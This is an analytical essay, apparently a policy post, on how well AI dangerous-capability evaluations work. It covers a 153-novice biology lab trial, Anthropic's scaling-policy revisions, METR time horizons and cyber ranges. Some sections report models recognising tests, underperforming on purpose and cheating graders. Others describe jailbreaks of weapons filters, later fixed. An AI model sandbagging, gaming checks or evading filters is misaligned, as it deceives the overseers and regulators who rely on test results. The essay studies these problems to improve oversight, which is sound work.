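The formula also assumes that a legislature that waits will adopt the good test as soon as it exists. If passing the law took two years, about as long as in Transformer's example of slow legislation, the good regime would start in year seven whether or not the legislature had waited. Any positive *b* would then justify adopting the weak rule now. The delay could be even longer if the political opportunity passed, for instance if the public concern that followed an accident faded. But legislators who had fought hard for a weak law might be unwilling to return to the subject.

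A rule might also disappear before a good test replaces it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading AI companies have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. Losing a weak rule early ends whatever benefit it brought, but also keeps it from blocking a better one. The loss would be greater if the rule's failure made legislators reluctant to try again when a good test was ready.

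## How well the tests work so far

The best evidence on whether dangerous-capability evaluations work comes from biology, where researchers have supplemented written tests by watching novices attempt practical work with a model's help. By early 2025 the leading models were beating specialists on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Taken at face value, that score implied that o3 would be an excellent adviser to a beginner in a laboratory.

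### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Until 2025 hardly anyone had checked whether the tests work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which some participants had the company's model Claude and others had only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, and both groups did surprisingly well. But the pilot had only eight participants, and the laboratory work was basic.

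In the summer of 2025 a nonprofit called Active Site ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's senior authors was Luca Righetti, who had called for this kind of test the year before. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. For eight weeks, both groups spent four hours a day, five days a week, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that companies run alongside them.

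The tasks resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from then tested whether it met the required standard.

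The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), and five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A gap that small could easily be chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task:

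| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. That difference was significant, but Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so one of them might well have looked significant by chance.

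The main comparison is also less conclusive than it looks, because so few people finished. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, and the researchers calculated that this left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

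The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success, although the model put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85 per cent. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Its most useful result is the upper limit, which shows that an average effect much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely for these models, people and tasks.

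People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This matters because someone with more than eight weeks might have finished.

### What the trial means for question-based tests

The models in the trial had done very well on biology questions, but they gave novices modest help at best. A high score on a set of questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can guide a beginner through the work. Karnofsky expected this in 2024, and the trial now provides experimental support.

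The gap has several possible causes, with different consequences for later models. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work. Those with AI lost some confidence in it between weeks two and eight, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

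The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. As a result, participants with AI were no more likely than the others to order the right materials, though they placed their first orders sooner. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported on a new analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding novices back.

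Hands-on skill was only part of the problem. Bad advice was another, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models have corrected it. A model from mid-2025 chose the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of assembling them, while a model from 2026 chose the right ones. The 2025 result therefore offers little reassurance about the models now on sale. How much the newer models help is still unknown, because accurate advice is only a proxy for success in the laboratory, and nobody has published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

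The trial also cannot show whether a low score on the questions is good evidence of safety, because every model that Active Site offered was among the best of its time and participants could switch between them. It therefore provides some evidence about false alarms but almost none about missed dangers. To test whether low scores indicate safety, researchers would need to run the same experiment with models that had low, middling and high scores, and see whether the help they gave rose with the scores.

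Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A real attacker might have more time, some training or better software, and could study in the evenings, which the participants had agreed not to do. The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. Nobody knows whether, on balance, the trial overstates or understates what a real attacker could do.

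The results surprised the kind of people governments might ask about the danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the results before they were known. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. A company that can't run a trial may have to ask experts how much its model would help a novice, and in this case most of them would have greatly overestimated it.

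The forecasters thought the trial measured something relevant to the danger. After learning the results, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a repeat found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They expected only 7 per cent of an AI-assisted group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, but they made that forecast before there was evidence that newer models give better advice.

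The most informative experiments are also likely to be the most out of date, because a trial like this takes a long time compared with the life of a model. Claude Opus 4, one of the models on offer, had been on sale for nine months when the results came out. That was fast by the standards of medicine, where researchers have run many more trials of AI. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the typical randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the typical preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) tested one released three months earlier. It also found that the average lag across all kinds of study had risen from four months at the start of 2023 to about 18.

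### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in its biological testing. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes results from a multiple-choice virology test. Human experts scored 22 per cent and the company's best model scored 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that Anthropic considers too weak to need its stricter safeguards, scored 40 per cent. Because both models scored well above the experts, Anthropic can't use the test to determine which of them is dangerous, and it now reports the scores only to show the trend.

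A more demanding test did not clearly show whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed Anthropic's threshold. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average. Those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set the threshold at 2.8 times, or 70 per cent, which was well within the margin of error it gave for the 63 per cent score, 13 points either way. Every plan contained mistakes serious enough to make it fail.

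The novices in Active Site's laboratory had access to the same model. Judged by the written plans, the model appeared to more than double what people could do. The best estimate for laboratory tasks, with several models available, was a 1.4-fold increase. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures what the policy is about, which is uplift in successfully making and releasing a weapon. A company could get a different answer by choosing a different proxy.

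Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters, and it could test only safe substitutes for the real tasks. More test questions of the same kind would not resolve any of these problems.

The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, and whose results it found ambiguous, was very probably Active Site's. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues list the Forum and Sentinel Bio among their three funders, and thank four Anthropic employees for help with the study. The match is still an inference, because Anthropic did not name the study, and its September post said the evidence was yet to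 be gathered, although Active Site's participants had finished two weeks earlier. If it was the same study, a company whose models were being tested helped to pay for it. The researchers state that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

Other developers have had similar trouble with quick tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biological evaluations of eight companies in June 2025. Most relied on publicly described sets of questions, and models had rapidly reached top scores on all of them, including those designed to test practical laboratory skills. It was uncertain what these scores meant for biological risk.

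### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A low score is less reassuring because testers can't be sure they have seen the best a model can do. Better methods of drawing out a model's abilities have sometimes produced very large gains. For example, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit many more software flaws when it had better supporting tools.

In biology, the result also depends on the person using the model. On written biology tasks, novices with AI have been about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but less accurate than the models working alone, so they evidently failed to use some of what the models could do. In Active Site's trial, 40 per cent of the people with AI never uploaded an image, even though much of the work involved judging things by eye. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but some participants barely used it and others used it constantly.

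Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who uploaded more images. The trial may still have underestimated the models because people used them badly, since frequent use is not necessarily skilled use. The researchers suggested that future trials give participants more training.

A test result can go out of date even if the model stays the same, which is a problem for policy. People get better at using AI, and other companies build tools around the model that its developer never tested. A model that gave little help to novices in 2025 might give more to the same people two years later, and a developer that tests only before release would miss the change.

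### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation becomes harder if a model can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over one experimental OpenAI training run. How common the problem is in models on sale can't be inferred from a single run. But awareness rose during training, so a developer could start with a model that rarely recognised tests and finish with one that often did. Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, which may omit some of what influences the model.

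A test result can still be accurate if the model recognises that it is being tested. The concern is that the model might do worse on purpose, for example because its training has taught it that high scores on some subjects lead to restrictions. Researchers have shown that models can selectively underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, but mostly in experiments set up to produce this behaviour. Those experiments do not show how often models do it unprompted.

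Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of behaviour, such as whether a model follows its instructions when it has a chance to cheat. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it would in real use. In both cases, any error is likely to make the model look safer than it is.

Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence from its tests, and concluded that it could not. It based this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on further evaluations of whether the model could secretly sabotage its work. This is reasonable evidence about a model with limited skills, but it will become less useful as models improve, because a model that can fool the first set of tests might also fool the tests for deception.

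The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence, drawing on advice from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. It concluded that reliable safety testing before release had become harder over the previous year, because more models could distinguish tests from real use and more of them exploited loopholes in the tests. As a result, the report said, dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment".

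### Scores that are too high

A loophole can also make a model look more capable than it is. This is a particular problem in tests of agents, AI systems that use software to carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The grader is often a simple program that checks whether the computer ended up in the right state. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one of the seven, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks.

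A test with no single disastrous fault can still be a poor one, because smaller errors can add up. In an example by Caban, a test loses 30 per cent of its validity to badly chosen tasks, 20 per cent to simulated users who behave unlike real people, and 25 per cent to poor grading. If these losses are independent, 42 per cent of the validity is left (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and validity is hard to express as a percentage.

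Caban also looked at whether researchers check that their graders agree with each other, which should be among the easiest things to establish about a test. Of the 55 papers he examined, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrected for chance. He picked the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion in the whole field may be lower.

### METR's time horizon

Most tests have a maximum score, and once models reach it, the test can no longer be used to compare them. METR tried to avoid this by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may itself spend minutes or many hours on a task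 that takes people two hours.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time that a task takes a person and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and *k* is 1. It would then complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

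METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, has advantages over a set of biology questions. Task length means something outside the test, and METR can use the same scale for models that are years apart. But the method needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including some that the model usually fails. METR could not estimate the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview more precisely than "at least 16 hours", because only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. One more success on those 5 tasks would have changed the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

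The obvious remedy is to write more long tasks, but this is expensive because METR needs to know how long each task takes a person. For a task that takes two working weeks, METR would have to find several experts and pay each of them for that time, and some of them would fail the task.

Cheating made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest figure is about a day and a half of human work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks. More computing power would not narrow that range, because the disagreement is about what should count as a success. An attempt that exploits a flaw in the grader does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may make the model look weaker than it is.

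If a law set a threshold at 40 hours, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under one scoring method and far above it under another. A developer would therefore have an interest in which method the regulator chose. If the rules counted cheating as failure, a developer might even benefit from a model that cheated often, because the failures would lower its score.

Time horizons also measure only part of what matters. Anthropic wants to know whether its models could take over research and development and greatly accelerate it. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged this risk to be very low because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to do all the work involved. It also wanted new ways of measuring this as models reached the limits of the current ones. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the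 Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its judgment. This doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high.

### Tests in which evaluators can see the attack succeed

The tests are more reliable in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks built for practice attacks. An evaluator places a model on the network and sees how far it gets. If the model takes control of its target machine, it has carried out the attack, so evaluators don't have to guess from its answers whether it could.

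This is possible because a practice cyberattack can be almost the same as a real one without hurting anybody. Biologists can't run an equivalent test. Testing on a cyber range also doesn't require 153 volunteers or a whole summer. Evaluators can reset the network and run the same attack many times, try different prompts and tools, and get a result while the model is still new.

A model's success on a cyber range, a simulated computer network used to test hacking skills, is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, provided that the network resembles the ones attackers would face. A range may have no staff watching for intruders, for example, so a model that succeeds on it could be caught quickly in a real company. As with any other test, a failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

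Evaluators can also compare test results with what happens outside the test. Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI tools in real cyberattacks. These cases show which skills attackers actually use, and evaluators could check whether their tests had detected those skills. There is no comparable record for biological weapons.

Even in biology, the tests provide some useful information. In Anthropic's planning trial, participants scored 1.53 times as much as the control group with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4, and 2.53 times with the more capable Opus 4, which is a sensible order. Tests can evidently distinguish a much weaker model from a stronger one, and a developer can use this to decide which of its models deserve most attention. However, they are least reliable when a model is close to a threshold,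 which is when a policy depends on them most.

Realistic tests can put real systems at risk. To measure how well a model attacks computers, evaluators have to give it tools and a target, and they often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. If the practice network has an unnoticed internet connection, the model may be able to attack a real system. Unsafe test set-ups led Anthropic to halt external cyber evaluations in July 2026. A halt is a sensible response, but while it lasts, the company learns less about its models' cyber abilities, the area in which testing works best.

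Evaluators could make such tests safer by isolating them more strictly. But a heavily restricted network looks less like a real one, so a model might recognise the test more easily. The network might also leave out services that a real attacker would exploit.

### Acting without a clear answer

Companies have dealt with this uncertainty mainly by adding safeguards before they have an answer, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to new models that year, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks, strengthening its controls because it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level.

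OpenAI took about a month to conclude that Astra was over the threshold. Anthropic was still unsure about Opus 4 nine months after its release, and by then it was selling more capable models. One likely reason OpenAI could decide faster is that evaluators can watch a model break into a computer. However, OpenAI was judging its own model by its own threshold, so its confidence does not prove that it was right.

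A precautionary trigger changes the purpose of the tests. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required the stricter safeguards for every model it judges, from automated tests, to have similar or greater general capabilities. It reserves the expensive trials with human participants for less capable models, to find out whether those safeguards are unnecessary for them. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary expense and inconvenience. A danger can still be missed, but only if a model is weaker than Opus 4 on the automated tests and also does badly in the trial.

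The strongest models don't get the most informative tests. Anthropic's summary of the evidence on Opus 4.6 used Opus 4's results for the planning trial and for the extended questioning by Deloitte's specialists, because Anthropic had not repeated either with the new model. New results would not have changed the safeguards Opus 4.6 received, but they would have helped outsiders see how fast the danger was growing and whether the safeguards designed for Opus 4 were still strong enough.

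So far, Anthropic has found that it can introduce the stricter safeguards at reasonable cost. Customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from the filters, and one large life sciences company may have up to 10,000 exemptions. Under these conditions, a developer can tolerate many false alarms.

A long pause in development, or a rule that bound every company, would be much harder to justify if the only argument were that nobody could rule out a danger. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching one of its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it was unsure whether any model had reached one, which left it with what it called "a weak external case". It gave this as one of its reasons for revising its policy in February 2026.

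## Whether policy has improved the tests

Anthropic's policy may have led to better tests than would otherwise exist, even though it did not settle whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous. Karnofsky hoped for this improvement in 2024, and the number of years a rule saves in the earlier calculation depends on it. Companies that have to test will pay for tests and hire people to run them, and they may give outside evaluators more access to their models. A threshold also gives researchers something definite to measure, and publishing the results lets other people find mistakes. All of this has happened to some extent since 2023, but it is harder to show that policy caused it.

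### Money and staff

In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. Anthropic published its first policy five months later, so company commitments can't explain that funding. A government can also pay for research on tests without making any company act on the results.

People disagree more about why the nonprofits grew. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about Anthropic's revised policy, one critic estimated that about 60 per cent of the talent and funding in AI safety had gone into plans built around if-then commitments. The critic had assessed METR and Apollo Research for grants and talked to people who were thinking of joining them, and remembered the company policies as central to those conversations. Another reader thought the estimate was too high.

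Karnofsky replied that the emphasis on evaluations came before the commitments and had attracted more resources "at pretty much every point in time". Neither side gave budgets or staff numbers. Karnofsky was defending the commitments, but if his account is right, much of the growth in testing may not have depended on them.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in the same discussion that only two or three of its employees had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter listed fourteen who had already been involved in AI safety in some way, often for years. The difference matters because hiring an evaluator from other safety research leaves fewer people doing that research, while hiring someone straight from university adds to the number of people working on safety.

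The best example of a threshold leading to funding for a test is the long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, which was very probably Active Site's. Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4 gave it a practical reason to pay for a better test. But the trial might have gone ahead anyway, because Righetti had been calling for such trials since 2024 and Active Site's had other funders.

### Access for outside evaluators

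In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, six companies promised at the White House to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

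Anthropic said that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this information, so that they understand its systems almost as well as it does, and to publish their conclusions.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies could make the tests better as well as more credible. An outsider who gets a finished model for a few days may not be able to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor prompt. An embedded evaluator could compare the score with what employees achieve using the same model in their daily work.

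In February, Anthropic's policy had required outside review of its risk assessments only for models much more capable than those it had at the time. Karnofsky explained that a reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticise the company publicly, and that Anthropic had almost no experience with such reviews. He hoped that a future requirement would push the company to start practising early.

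By October Anthropic had gone further than the policy required. That fits his hope, but the summer's security incidents could also explain it. At the end of November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of American law. Anthropic's own arrangement with METR was only about six weeks old then, so it is too early to know whether it will improve the tests.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

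Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until the company knew more about the models that would need them. Anthropic hoped that its teams would treat the safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would introduce similar policies.

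The policy also contained a promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

The second version, in October 2024, defined the thresholds separately from the safeguards. Anthropic's version 2.2, from May 2025, had four:

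| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic would require |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and against theft by attackers not working for a state |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet specified |
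| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |

Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The other trigger was six months passing, because people might have found better ways to draw out a model's abilities in that time. Anthropic set a fixed period because it had no way to measure how much those improvements mattered, a gap in the science that writing the policy exposed but did not fill.

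A clear target can also become obsolete quickly. Anthropic considered both AI research thresholds ruled out if it could show that a model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Less than a year later, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. The two measures are not identical, but the most capable models are probably now too capable for this test to be useful.

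Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, and Anthropic published version 3.0 a year later. This version separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the old link between capabilities and safeguards is now in the recommendations. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

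Version 3.0 introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards against them.

The thresholds have kept changing. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 lists new ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. METR had earlier criticised the company's reasoning about automated research. Publication may therefore have led to a better standard, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

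### A better filter

When Anthropic reviewed the policy in February 2026, it concluded that the policy had led it to build stronger safeguards, that other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and that governments had drawn on them. It did not list a better capability test among these successes. It also concluded that the thresholds were too ambiguous to create agreement about the risks, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

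The clearest success was the classifiers, which block weapons-related content. Karnofsky believes that researchers gave them priority largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to run the classifiers cheaply inside the company's products, other staff had to deal with wrongly blocked customers, and partners selling the models had to use the same protection. He thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have cared about this, and the protection would have been weak. He is still unsure whether it was worth so much effort.

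Outsiders disagreed about how strong the protection was. One commenter claimed that anyone could get past it with roughly ten hours' work, citing an example about the nerve agent sarin. But sarin is a chemical weapon, and Anthropic's claim covered only biological weapons at that point. One of the researchers behind the example then said the team had later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours' work. The team reported the flaw, and their method no longer works.

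This exchange shows why filters are easier to improve than capability tests. Someone who gets dangerous advice past a filter has shown that it failed, and the company can fix it and try the same attack again. When a capability test misses a danger, the result doesn't show that anything was missed.

Another example is a goal in Anthropic's Roadmap. In February 2026 the company set out to build a system that could find ways past its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties on its biological filters. Anthropic judged the result itself, but this is good evidence that a public goal can produce a better test. The test measures how well a safeguard works, though,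 not whether a model is dangerous.

### How a commitment can distort a measurement

Karnofsky concluded that a commitment works best when its goal is ambitious but achievable. He compared this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster trying to beat his own record than trying to beat the world record. Blocking weapons advice was hard but achievable. But the safeguards for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, which would have to withstand attacks by states, were far from achievable in the time available.

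Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

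Commercial pressure can distort a result without anyone lying. Evaluators have to choose the tasks, how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities, and what counts as success, and several choices are often defensible. If a result would halt the company's main business, people will look much harder for mistakes in the test that produced it, and they will usually find some because every test has flaws. A test that clears the model may have just as many flaws, but people are less likely to look for them.

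The test in the earlier example, which detects 70 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a company runs three analyses on each model, each as accurate as that test, and treats the model as dangerous only if all three flag it. If their errors are independent, the detection rate falls to 34 per cent (0.7³). Of 50 dangerous models among 1,000, about 33 would pass instead of 15. A model that passed would have a 3.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, about twice the chance with one test. In practice the three analyses would share many errors, so the effect would probably be smaller.

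The pressure to interpret test results favorably depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic was able to give Opus 4 the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but its policy also required it to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. Without that confirmation, it might have had to pause, so it had a much stronger reason to find the evidence on ASL-4 reassuring.

This is one person's account of one company, and he had spent a year arguing for the change his account supports. He gave no example of a judgement the pressure had altered. But his admission casts doubt on Anthropic's earlier assessments, so he had some reason not to make it.

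A company can also relieve the pressure by weakening the safeguards that a threshold requires. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's intent. Outsiders can see when a company weakens a written requirement, but they may never find out that it interpreted a test generously.

Karnofsky expected Risk Reports to be easier to write honestly because they only have to describe the risk, not show that a model is below a threshold to avoid a pause. The August report acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. This fits his expectation, although a company could also admit such limitations under a stricter policy.

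Writing a report can itself be useful. When Anthropic compiled its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky found that gathering everything in one place made the biggest weaknesses easier to see. Later, when colleagues considered loosening a safeguard, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

But a company can describe a danger honestly and then do nothing about it. Another way to reduce the distortion would be to keep the consequences of crossing a threshold but let someone other than the company decide whether the model has crossed it. Embedded evaluators could do this if they had the authority, but so far Anthropic has promised them only access and the freedom to publish.

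### The critics' reading

Many people outside Anthropic saw version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that people had relied on the company's commitments and that abandoning them would make it harder to trust AI companies in future, but he credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

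Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it didn't make sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky, by contrast, wrote that the main reason for the revision was to correct design flaws. He added that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy and that he had never seen a pause by one company as a core goal.

Karnofsky's account still supports much of the critics' reading. Anthropic expected its models to reach the higher thresholds soon, could not meet the requirements without something like a pause, and removed the commitment before it took effect. Karnofsky thought a pause by one company would do little good while its rivals continued, but the critics thought the promise was only worth something if Anthropic kept it when doing so was hard.

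The revision may also discourage work on better tests, because researchers have less reason to spend years on an accurate test for a threshold if companies are likely to change it when a model gets close. In a second post, thezvi described version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and relayed another critic's concern about whether Anthropic trusts itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause. Karnofsky's description of the pressure inside the company partly supports that concern.

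### Rewards for alarming results

Evaluators also face incentives that have little to do with thresholds. Leicht argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the current system rewards dramatic findings about what a model can do, which get attention in the press and on social media. It is much harder to interest people in how often a model behaves dangerously, because dangerous behaviour makes almost as good a headline if it happens 1 per cent of the time as if it happens half the time.

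Developers benefit too, because a frightening capability suggests a powerful product. They can encourage this kind of research through the access they give evaluators and the results they choose to feature. Leicht worried that evaluators would therefore neglect studies of how models tend to behave and how much harm a particular capability would add in practice.

People can also interpret dramatic results in opposite ways. If a model deceives its supervisors in a test, people who were already worried see a dangerous ability, while sceptics reply that the testers prompted it to misbehave. Legislators will find it hard to agree on a threshold while the two sides dispute what the result means.

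Leicht also feared that people would get used to companies releasing models despite alarming results. If no disaster followed, opponents of regulation could cite those releases as a reason to ignore evaluators. He wanted each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from not releasing the model to releasing it without limits. The Belfer Center's study of how companies responded to outside findings suggests that they often take no action.

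His argument about incentives is plausible, but he didn't measure how evaluators divide their time. Active Site's trial is a counterexample, since its funders paid for a slow, careful study that could easily have produced an undramatic result, which it did. Leicht and Karnofsky also describe conflicting pressures. A developer may want its model to look impressively dangerous, but not dangerous enough to trigger an expensive duty.

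### What 194,955 questions left out

In his 2026 paper, Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or develop AI on its own. These abilities are central to the fear that people could lose control of AI, so the analysis seems to show that testing has neglected the most serious dangers. Caban describes the gap as extending across "the entire public benchmark corpus".

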